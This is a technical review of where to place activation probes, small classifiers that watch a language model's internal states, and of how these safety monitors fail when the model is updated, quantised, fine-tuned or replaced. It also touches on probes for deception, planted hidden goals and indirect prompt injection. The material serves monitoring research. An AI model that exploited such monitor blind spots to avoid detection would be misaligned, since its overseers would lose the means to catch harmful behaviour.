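# Where to place activation monitors when the model architecture changes

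## What an activation monitor is and what a change of model can break

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state while the model processes a text, and raises an alarm when that state resembles those that a particular kind of unwanted text produces. Developers have built such monitors to detect personal data, deceptive answers and requests for help with cyberattacks, among other things. Having a second language model judge every conversation can double the cost of running the first, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. An activation monitor costs less because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. But updating or replacing the model changes those numbers. The monitor may then miss things it used to catch or raise alarms over harmless text, and sometimes it cannot run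 at all.

The problem is now practical. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, and Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) uses a probe as its first stage (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Developers soon replace the models that such systems monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, and by September Anthropic had documented a successor, Fable 5.1. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) assumes that each new model needs its own probe, with new labels. Other researchers have found old probes that kept most of their accuracy on a new model, so whether a monitor still works seems to depend on what changed and on which part of the monitor one considers.

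### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an adjustment from the token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the token's vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for a given token after a given layer is the activation at that layer. The model uses the activation after the last layer to predict the next token.

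The depth of the stack is the number of layers, and its width is the length of each activation vector. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activation vectors, or about 13 million numbers, and most monitors use a very small fraction of them.

### Building the monitor

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier, called a "probe", to each layer of image-recognition networks.

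A developer building a probe for a language model starts with labelled examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. These labels describe the prompt, so they stay correct when the model changes. Labels can also describe the model's behaviour. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) includes a task in which the label records whether the model changes its answer to match a user's bias. For a task like this, a new model may need new labels even for old prompts.

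The developer runs every example through the model and records the activation h at one chosen layer l. Each token in a prompt has its own activation at that layer, so the developer needs a rule for reducing these to one score. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) keeps only the last token's activation. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens, and the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages over the whole prompt.

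Next comes the fitting. A linear probe has a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and an offset b. Its score is

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

where d is the width. A standard procedure called logistic regression chooses w and b so that harmful examples tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. In geometrical terms w is a direction in a space of d dimensions, and the score measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score exactly where it was, a point that Tsatsos stresses. An update can therefore push activations a long way without the probe registering anything.

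Last, the developer picks a threshold T, and the monitor flags an input if its score reaches T. Developers often score a set of harmless prompts not used in fitting and set T so that only 1% of them reach it. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

The finished monitor consists of a layer, a direction with its offset, and a threshold. Researchers call a probe frozen when they apply it as is after the model changes, and refit when they retrain it with labels on the changed model.

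### Ranking and flagging

Suppose a monitor scores ten prompts. The five harmless ones get −3, −2, −1, 0 and 2, and the five harmful ones get 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. The exception is the pair in which the harmful prompt scores 1 and the harmless prompt scores 2. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

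That calculation doesn't use a threshold. With T at 1, the monitor flags all five harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones, so its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 20%. With T at 3, it flags no harmless prompts but misses one harmful one, so the rates drop to 80% and 0%. Each pair of rates is called an operating point, and the AUROC is 0.96 at both.

A deployed monitor usually needs a very low false-positive rate, because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day gets 10,000 false alarms. The threshold for such a low rate depends only on the highest-scoring harmless prompts, while AUROC averages over all of them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, a monitor that combined activations with other signals reached an AUROC of 0.957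 but caught only 64% of its targets when false positives were limited to 5%, short of the 80% the study had set as the minimum to be useful.

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs are used to measure it. At the classifier's default threshold of zero, the probes that Tsatsos built on four base models flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A rate reported without the inputs it was measured on is little help in predicting how the monitor will behave in deployment, even if the model stays the same.

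### Four kinds of update

Quantisation stores a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. The layers then compute with these rounded weights, but the number of layers and their width stay the same.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that uses relatively few computing resources. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of thin matrices, whose products the model adds to some of its weight matrices. The developer can keep these additions separate or merge them into the weights. Either way, the model's width and depth stay the same.

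Instruction tuning turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a chat assistant by training it on instructions paired with suitable answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. This training can change every weight in the network, but it normally does not add layers or widen the activation.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama base models on 800,000 samples that it had curated with its reasoning model R1. A student made this way keeps the width and depth of its base model, which may differ from the teacher's.

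A monitor built on a base model will therefore at least run on that model's quantised, fine-tuned, instruction-tuned and distilled versions. Duan's definition of an update requires the architecture to stay the same, so layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it. The monitor will sometimes run on a developer's new numbered releases too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared pairs of public checkpoints that included version increments. No pair differed in width or number of layers, although some differed in vocabulary size or in how the model encodes token positions. A monitor built on a distillation teacher may not run on the student, which can have a different width or number of layers.

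### What can go wrong

When the activations keep the same shape, a frozen monitor will run on the new model and produce scores, but those scores may not be useful.

An update may change the best layer for a concept, which is the layer where a probe scores highest on data it wasn't trained on. If it does, the monitor reads from a layer where the concept is now harder to detect, and a probe refit at another layer will outperform one refit at the old layer. But the choice of best layer is noisy even in an unchanged model. When Tsatsos repeated it on eight overlapping portions of the same prompts, the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 12 to 23, so a difference of a few layers between an old model and a new one may mean nothing. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often use relative depth, which is the layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 is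 halfway up a 32-layer model but a third of the way up a 48-layer one.

A worse possibility is that the new model does not hold the concept at any layer in a form that a linear probe can read. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for a signal of how badly a model is predicting the next token, beyond what its expressed confidence reveals. In the Llama family, the one-billion-parameter model had this signal, but the three- and eight-billion-parameter models did not have it at any layer Carmichael measured. This target is subtle, and the result does not imply that something as coarse as the harmfulness of a request disappears in the same way. It does mean that a developer cannot assume a new model has the signal a monitor needs. If the signal is absent, refitting the probe, which fixes most other problems, will not help.

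The signal can also survive at the same layer while its direction rotates. In each model, the direction runs from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones, and the rotation is the angle between the old direction and the new one. In the simplest case, where each class forms a round cloud of the same spread and the probe points along the old direction, a frozen probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90. So a frozen probe should still work after a moderate rotation, and Tsatsos found rotations of 17 to 35 degrees in instruction-tuned and distilled successors with hardly any change in AUROC. But Duan found that many frozen probes lost a good deal of AUROC after LoRA fine-tuning. Probes refit on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, which is evidence that the signal remained but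 its direction had moved.

Finally, the scores may shift across the threshold. If we add 2 to every score in the ten-prompt example, with T still at 1, the order and the AUROC of 0.96 stay the same, but three of the five harmless prompts now reach the threshold instead of one. The false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%. A downward shift would instead let harmful prompts through. Real updates also cause such shifts. In the largest rise that Shire and Kim measured, the false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12% with almost no change in AUROC, so a developer who checked only the ranking would not notice.

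These faults can occur together. Rotation may lower a probe's AUROC while its scores also drift. Adjusting the threshold T would then correct the false alarm rate but would not restore the lost detections.

Changing a model's width or depth causes a more basic problem. Two of the models that Alpman and Altun studied belong to Google's Gemma 4 family, but one has 42 layers and a width of 2,560, and the other has 48 layers and a width of 3,840. The dot product of a weight vector w with 2,560 entries and an activation with 3,840 is undefined, so the old probe cannot produce a score. If only the depth changes, the dot product is still defined, but the old layer number no longer marks the corresponding place in the stack.

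A probe can also fail when moved between models of the same shape. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe from one will run on the other without an error message. But the two models were trained separately, and nothing in their training gives the 500th number of an activation the same meaning in both. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with deliberately planted hidden goals, in which a direction used for detection generalised well between models that shared a base model but not across different base models. A move between unrelated models of the same width may be more dangerous in practice than one between models of different widths, because a mismatch in width stops the program, whereas a probe on an unrelated model of the same width keeps returning numbers that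 look like scores.

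## How the layer is chosen and how readability is measured

A monitor reads one layer, so its developer must choose that layer before setting a direction or a threshold. Developers usually run a layer sweep, in which they fit a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best score. A sweep takes little compute, but the best score can easily be higher than the monitor's score in use. Which layer wins also depends on how the developer defines "readable".

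### The sweep, step by step

The developer first splits the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The model processes each example once, and the developer saves the activations at each layer, combining them across tokens into a single vector. A 32-layer model therefore gives 32 vectors per example. The developer then fits one probe per layer on the training set, scores each probe on the validation set, and chooses the layer with the highest score. The developer uses the test set only after making this choice, to score the chosen probe and report the result.

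The split has to keep near-duplicates together. If some XSTest prompts were in the training set and others with the same alarming words were in the validation set, a probe could score well just by recognizing those words. Tsatsos therefore merged the 18 types of prompt into eight groups and held out one group at a time for testing. To choose the layer, Tsatsos fitted a simple classifier on six of the other seven groups and scored it on the seventh, rotating which group was left out. The final probe was a logistic regression at that layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, similarly kept both sentences of each matched pair, one expressing a concept and the other not, on the same side of the split.

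Some developers skip the validation set, pick the layer with the highest test score, and report that score, which inflates the result. Suppose a concept is equally readable at all 32 layers and every probe has a true accuracy of 90%. On 100 test prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies would average about 96%, two standard errors above the true accuracy.

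In a real model the errors are correlated, because all the probes use the same prompts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. With a correlation of 0.8 between any two layers, the inflation in this example falls to just under 3 points, which is still about as large as the biggest AUROC change Tsatsos saw on XSTest when moving a probe to a successor model. The bias can also make a harmless update look harmful. If the old model's score was the highest across layers partly by luck, and the new model's score comes from the same layer without selection, the score will tend to fall even if nothing about the concept has changed.

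### Three meanings of "most readable"

The most direct measure is how well a probe does on examples it was not trained on. For a layer l and N held-out examples, the accuracy is

A_probe(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[sign(w_l·hᵢ + b_l) = yᵢ],

where hᵢ is the activation of example i at that layer, yᵢ is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers often use AUROC instead.

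A second measure needs no classifier. It divides the distance between the two class averages by the spread of the activations around them. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, defines it as

S(l) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)).

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average activations of the two classes at layer l, and tr Σ is the within-class variance summed over all components of the activation.

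The third measure, called the logit lens, uses the model's own output head, the part that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since activations have the same width at every layer, the head also runs on earlier ones. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the top-scoring token is the correct next token tᵢ:

A_lens(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax_v (W_U·norm(hᵢ))_v = tᵢ],

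where W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. The logit lens involves no training, but it works only for concepts that come with a known answer token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

These measures can pick three different layers in the same model. For example, a toy model might have activations with only two numbers, where two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of zero. Its vocabulary has one token for each class, and the output head chooses between them by the sign of the second number. The class averages differ only in the first number at layers 10 and 20, and only in the second at layer 30.

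| Layer | Distance between averages | Spread along that line | Spread at right angles | Best linear accuracy | S | Logit-lens accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 97.7% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 84.1% | 1.41 | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 77.3% | 1.06 | 77.3% |

A trained probe does best at layer 10. The classes there are four standard deviations apart along one direction, and the probe can ignore the large spread at right angles to it. The denominator of S includes all of that spread, so S is highest at layer 20 instead. The logit lens performs at chance until layer 30, where the difference between the classes first lies along the direction that the output head uses.

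Layer 10 in this example is plausible because, in real residual streams, a few of the numbers vary so much that they dominate the total variance. Henry also warns that two layers with the same S can differ in how well the best possible linear classifier would do on them.

Billa found a gap between the first measure and the third in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. A trained logistic regression exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but logit-lens accuracy across five families of questions, including arithmetic and geography, was zero up to layer 15 and peaked between layers 23 and 25. Billa was studying steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Across 24 concept families and five models, a concept's peak logit-lens accuracy predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering at the early layers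 of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, although probes could read the concept there.

A monitor only has to read the concept, so the relevant measure is how well the probe performs on held-out data. A developer who will run the monitor at a 1% false-positive rate has good reason to compare layers by the share of harmful prompts the probe catches at that rate, because that share may not be highest at the layer with the highest AUROC.

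Probe scores can also be too high to distinguish between layers. Henry fitted logistic regressions for 17 concepts in six models, with 400 training examples and activations of 2,048 to 2,560 numbers. The held-out AUROC was exactly 1 in 67% of cases. When several layers get a perfect score on a small validation set, the software picks whichever it lists first, and the developer needs harder examples to tell the layers apart.

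Switching to a simpler classifier would break many of these ties, but it may rank the wrong layer highest. On the same data, a classifier using the direction between the class averages had a mean AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of the gap came from the 22 of 102 cases where the simpler method scored below 0.95. In those cases, logistic regression scored 0.119 higher on average. Several of them involved the severity of a threat or whether an action was authorised, which a safety monitor might look for.

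### Why middle layers often beat the last one

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks in which a program sorts, groups or compares texts using one vector per text. The models were the transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the older text encoder BERT, and Mamba, which has a different design called a state-space model. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

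Skean and colleagues' explanation is that the final activation of a model trained to predict the next token has to separate the possible next words, and much of the information the model has computed about the text may be irrelevant to that choice. They also found that Pythia's activations become compressed around the middle of the network, where they vary along fewer directions than in earlier or later layers. They argue that this compression discards surface noise and keeps the meaning.

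They used image models to test the role of the training objective. In AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. In four image transformers trained with other objectives, accuracy rose until the last layer.

The evidence that the training objective explains the middle layers' advantage is suggestive, but it comes from a single model, AIM. The case for compression is weaker. BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, shows little compression, yet its middle layers also beat its last. The comparison also slightly favors the middle layers, because it sets the best of many layers against one fixed layer. Even if all layers were equally good, the best would come out ahead by chance. This effect is unlikely to explain a 16% gain, but it could explain part of a 2% gain.

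Later work on monitors supports avoiding the last layer but not always reading the middle. Tsatsos ran 32 layer sweeps for harmful requests, eight in each of four models, and selected the last layer only once. The median selected layer was 53% to 83% of the way up, depending on the model. The last layer also needs care because, in the software that Tsatsos used, its saved vector has already gone through the model's final normalisation, unlike those from earlier layers. Billa's logit-lens scores collapsed at the last layer of a Qwen model, falling to 0.2% on geography questions. With a trained correction at each layer, the geography score there was 57.6%, so the answer was still in the activation and the measurement had caused the collapse.

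### How a direction turns from layer to layer

Choosing a layer also determines the direction, because the direction that separates two classes changes with depth. Let D_l be the difference between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one at layer l. The next layer adds an update to every activation, so

D_(l+1) = D_l + U_l,

where U_l is the difference between the average updates of the two classes. If U_l points the same way as D_l, the classes move further apart along the same line. If it has a part at right angles to D_l, the line turns. An update difference as long as D_l and at right angles to it turns the line by 45 degrees in a single layer. A probe trained at layer 12 may therefore fail at layer 20 of the same model, even if the concept is easier to read there.

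James Henry, an independent researcher, has measured this turning across many models. The first of two linked papers, *The Concept Allocation Zone*, starts from the curve of S over all layers, which often has several peaks. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for whether a text describes events in chronological order peaks at layer 4 (17% of the way up) and again at layer 12 (50%). Henry cuts the curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. Every layer belongs to some zone, and a concept has 2.2 zones per model on average. A zone can be very wide. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers.

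The second paper tracks each concept's direction through each zone in what Henry calls a geometric evolution map. It covers 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and data exfiltration, in 29 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Henry uses about 250 sentence pairs per concept and takes the activation at the last token. The cosine similarity between two layers' directions measures how far the concept's direction has rotated.

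The directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Some of this difference is noise, since each direction is estimated from a limited number of sentences. To measure the noise, Henry split the sentences in half and estimated the same layer's direction from each half. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, or about 14 degrees.

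The turning is probably real, but 73 degrees is not a precise estimate. Henry measured the noise only at the peak of each zone, where the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread, and an estimate from the start of a zone is likely to be noisier. The figure also depends on where the zones begin and end, because directions turn less in narrow zones. The largest turn in a single layer averaged about 52 degrees and hardly depends on zone width. Henry's cosines ignore sign, so a complete reversal would count as no turn, even though it would be the worst case for a monitor because harmful prompts would get the lowest scores.

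### Does it help to wait until the direction settles?

Henry proposed reading a concept just after its direction settles, at the "handoff layer". In each map, this is the first layer after a zone ends, or the model's last layer if the zone runs to the end. The obvious alternative is to read at the zone's peak, where S is highest but the direction may still be turning.

To compare the handoff layers with the peaks, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations at each and measured how much of the separation between the classes remained at the last layer. Removing a unit direction u means replacing each activation h with h − (h·u)u. Removal at the handoff layers left less separation than removal at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%). Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the result depends on the concept's direction.

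But the handoff layer is never earlier than the peak and usually comes later. A later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept before the final measurement. Henry therefore compared each handoff layer with another layer at a similar depth. The handoff layer won in 263 of 493 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. An earlier version of this control had seemed to favour the handoff strongly, but it removed the direction at an average of 2.6 layers on the handoff side and at only one on the other. That flawed design still gives the handoff a win rate of 94.5% on the current data.

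Henry corrected this in August 2026, in a revision that also withdrew a claim about architecture. In its first versions, from May, *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* reported that the method succeeded in 78.3% of trials in models with multi-head attention and 47.1% in models with grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory. With more models and new measurements, the handoff layer won for most concepts in 13 of 17 multi-head models and 6 of 9 grouped-query models, a difference that chance easily explains.

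The most relevant result for monitors comes from a smaller experiment in the revised paper. Henry compared held-out AUROC at the handoff layer and at the peak across six models and 17 concepts, using the same kind of classifier at both. The mean difference was 0.0055 with the direction between class averages, and the 95% interval included zero. There was no difference with a method based on principal components. The maps are good evidence that directions rotate with depth, but they have not yet led to a better rule for placing a monitor than an ordinary sweep over layers.

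The sentences are another weakness. Language models wrote all of them, and when people checked a sample, they found that the negative sentences for three of the 17 concepts, including deception, often expressed the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. The study also covers only base models, while most deployed models are chat assistants.

### How uncertain a best layer is

A sweep always returns a single layer, which makes the choice look more certain than it is. Tsatsos found a spread from layer 12 to layer 23 in Llama 3.1 8B, and other models had wide spreads too. In Qwen2.5-14B, the eight sweeps chose layers from 27 to 45 out of 48. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven sweeps chose layers 17 to 19 and the eighth chose 27. In Qwen2.5-32B, six chose layer 43, one chose 29 and one chose 47. Any two of these sweeps shared six of their seven groups of prompts, so sweeps on entirely fresh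 prompts would probably disagree more.

The choice of layer varies because the layers near the best one often score almost as well. An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts has a standard error of about 0.016. Comparing layers on the same prompts is somewhat more precise, since part of the error cancels, but a gap of 0.005 is still very weak evidence that one layer is better than another. Small changes in the data can therefore move the highest score to a distant layer without any real change in the model.

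A flat curve also means that the exact layer matters less. Tsatsos repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model, the median of the eight choices, and the results for moving probes to successors barely changed. Henry found the same pattern. Handoff layers chosen separately from two halves of the sentences matched in only 55% of cases. Yet the handoff beat the peak in 84.3% of cases when the layer was chosen from the same sentences used for the measurement, and in 83.6% when it was chosen from the other half. The handoff did unusually well in the eight models tested, but both figures come from those same models, so they can still be compared.

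Reporting a range of layers, such as every layer whose validation score is within one standard error of the best, would be more informative than reporting only the highest-scoring layer. A layer near the middle of that range is a safer choice than one at its edge because it leaves room for error in both directions. Comparing ranges is also a fairer test of whether an update has moved the best layer. If the old and new models' ranges overlap heavily, a difference between their highest-scoring layers is only weak evidence of a move.

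Some models need more data before this method works. In Gemma-2-2B, directions estimated from two halves of the sentences agreed with a cosine of only 0.76, and the two halves gave the same handoff layer for just 3 of 16 concepts. Trained classifiers still detected the concepts, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.999. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need about 15 times as many examples as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction between class averages. Splitting the data in half and comparing the results is an easy check before relying on a layer chosen this way.

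### Choosing a layer without labels

A sweep needs labels, which may be scarce for a new kind of misuse. Henry calls the direction between class averages unsupervised because it involves no trained classifier, but someone still has to label which sentences express the concept. Choosing a layer without any labels requires judging it by the general shape of its activations.

Effective rank is one such measure. It estimates how many directions the activations really use. A closely related version starts from pᵢ, the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction, and computes

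exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If the variance is spread evenly over four directions, the result is 4. If one direction has 97% of it and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2. Effective rank itself applies the same formula to the singular values of the activation matrix, which are the square roots of these variances before each set is scaled to sum to one. Other label-free measures capture how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next, or how far they move when typos are added to the text.

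Skean and colleagues compared measures of this kind with average performance on 32 text tasks, layer by layer, in Pythia-410M and BERT. All were strongly associated with performance. But Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and both the measures and the scores change gradually with depth. Many smooth curves would therefore show some association. The measures most strongly associated with performance also differed between the models. In Pythia they included curvature and two measures of robustness to typing errors, while in BERT they were a third robustness measure and the entropy of activations across texts. The tasks were general ones, such as sorting product reviews and finding duplicate questions. An association across layers is also weaker evidence than choosing a layer by one of these measures and then testing a monitor there.

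Even with better testing, a label-free measure would still produce only one ranking of the layers for a given set of texts, whatever the monitor is supposed to detect. In Henry's data, however, the handoff layer of the main zone lies on average 63% of the way up the model for whether a text is specific and 91% of the way up for the severity of a threat. Such a measure might narrow the range of layers worth sweeping, but a developer could not use it to choose different layers for different concepts.

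## How the best layer moves with model size and model family

A developer who moves a monitor to a larger model of the same family must choose which layer to read before fitting anything. The obvious options are to keep the old layer number, the relative depth, or the distance from the last layer. All three give the same layer if both models have the same number of layers, but otherwise the results can be dozens of layers apart.

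### One task in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The cleanest evidence on size comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built the statements from a public database of facts, in pairs that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version names the Marine Corps. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, trained on 100,000 labels.

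The table gives the best layer for each model size. Probe error is 1 − AUROC. The last two columns show which layer a developer would pick by carrying over the best layer from the smallest model, either by relative depth (two thirds of the way up) or by distance from the end (eight layers).

| Size | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Error saved over the last layer | Same relative depth as 0.5B | Same distance from the end as 0.5B |
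|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 | – | – |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 | 19 | 20 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 | 24 | 28 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 | 19 | 20 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 | 32 | 40 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 | 43 | 56 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 | 53 | 72 |

Across the six larger models, a monitor kept at the same relative depth is on average 3 layers from the best layer. The average is a little over 5 layers for a monitor kept at the same distance from the end, and 18 for one kept at layer 16.

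The layer number is a poor guide because it depends on how many layers the model has, which isn't determined by its parameter count. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and their best layers are 18 and 19, although the 7B model has about five times as many parameters. The 3B model has 36 layers, so a developer switching from 3B to 7B would have to move the monitor earlier, from layer 27 to layer 19.

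Keeping the layer number and keeping the relative depth both do worst on the jump from 0.5B to 72B. Layer 16 is only 20% of the way through the 72B model. The same relative depth gives layer 53, which is 11 layers before the best, and the same distance from the end gives layer 72, which is 8 layers after it. Wu and Wei report numbers only for the ends of their curves, so the exact error at each of these layers is unknown. At every size the first layer is close to chance, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48, while the last layer of the 72B model is only 0.018 worse than its best. Reading somewhat too late in this model therefore adds little error, but reading much too early could add a lot, so layer 16 is probably a far worse choice than layer 53.

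The choice of layer still matters in large models, because reading the last layer would add very roughly 30% to the error in both the smallest model and the largest. The error saved by avoiding the last layer shrinks from 0.084 at 0.5B to 0.018 at 72B, but the total error shrinks too. With a million labels, the same kind of probe had an error of about 0.26 at 0.5B and 0.06 at 72B.

Measurement noise is a minor concern here. Wu and Wei use test sets of 36,000 examples, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 is below 0.002. The main limitation is that the sweep covers only one task and one model family.

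### Counting back from the last layer

On a different task, distance from the last layer was a better guide to the best layer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was wrong. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and three question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (multiple-choice medicine). They read the activation either just before the answer began or near the end of the answer.

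Near the end of the answer, the median best layer across the three sets was 19 of 28 in the 0.6B model, 25 of 36 in the 8B model and 57 of 64 in the 32B model. These layers are 68%, 69% and 89% of the way up, but 9, 11 and 7 layers from the final layer. Before the answer, the medians for the 0.6B and 8B models were the same as near its end, and the median for the 32B model was layer 53, which is 11 from the final layer. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the best layer's distance from the final layer is more stable than its relative depth.

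The evidence for this rule is weaker than the medians suggest. Each median summarises only three best layers, and the 0.6B model's best layer on MedQA means very little, because the ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.514 there, so there was almost no signal to find at any layer. The distance also varies widely across tasks. Grouped by question set instead of by model, the median distance near the end of the answer was 15 layers for TriviaQA, 9 for GSM8K and 3 for MedQA.

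The rule also fails on the truth task, where the best layer was 8 to 10 layers from the end in the four smallest Qwen2.5 models and 16 to 19 in the three largest. Neither way of counting works for both tasks. In each family, though, the best layer was proportionally later in the largest model than in the smallest, at 80% against 67% for truth and 83% to 89% against 68% for wrong answers. A developer who moves to a much deeper Qwen model therefore has some reason to search at later relative depths as well as around the old one.

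### Studies in which the best depth scatters

Other studies have found best layers almost anywhere in the stack. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, also tried to predict wrong answers to trivia questions, reading the activation just before the answer. They tested seven models from three families:

| Model | Parameters | Best relative depth | AUROC before the answer |
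|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 9% | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 45% | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0% | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 47% | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 59% | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 25% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 85% | 0.630 |

The AUROCs cast doubt on Roy and colleagues' claim that the best layer varies systematically with scale and architecture. With the study's 500 questions, an AUROC near 0.63 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. If the true curve is fairly flat and only a little above chance, errors of that size can make almost any layer appear best. Pythia-160M scored below chance, so its "best" depth of 45% has no clear meaning.

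The two strangest results are both from the Pythia family. In Pythia-410M, the best layer was the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. If that result is right, the only information the probe had was which token came last in the prompt. Roy and colleagues warn that the result may be an artefact of how they extracted the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, the best layer was at 25% depth, much earlier than in the 1.4B model, and the AUROC was lower.

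They link the late peak in Qwen2.5-7B to instruction tuning. But that model also differs from the Pythia models in its design and training data, and they didn't test its base version. The Qwen3 results are a better guide for this kind of task, because Mrykhin and Malykh trained on 6,000 to 10,000 examples per question set and chose each layer using separate validation data.

A study of prompt injection is much harder to dismiss as noise. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result shown to the agent contained such an attack. They tested the probes on 16 settings in which the attack, the agent's instructions and the group of tasks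 were all absent from training. The signal was strong in all eight models, with the best layer's AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 in each.

The best layers were nonetheless far apart: layer 2 of 32 (6% depth) in Qwen3.5-9B, 7 of 24 (29%) in Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of 64 (28%) in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 (49%) in GLM-5.2. The other four models peaked at greater relative depths. Dong and colleagues conclude that the most predictive layer depends on the model, and they recommend sweeping the layers of each new model on a small calibration set.

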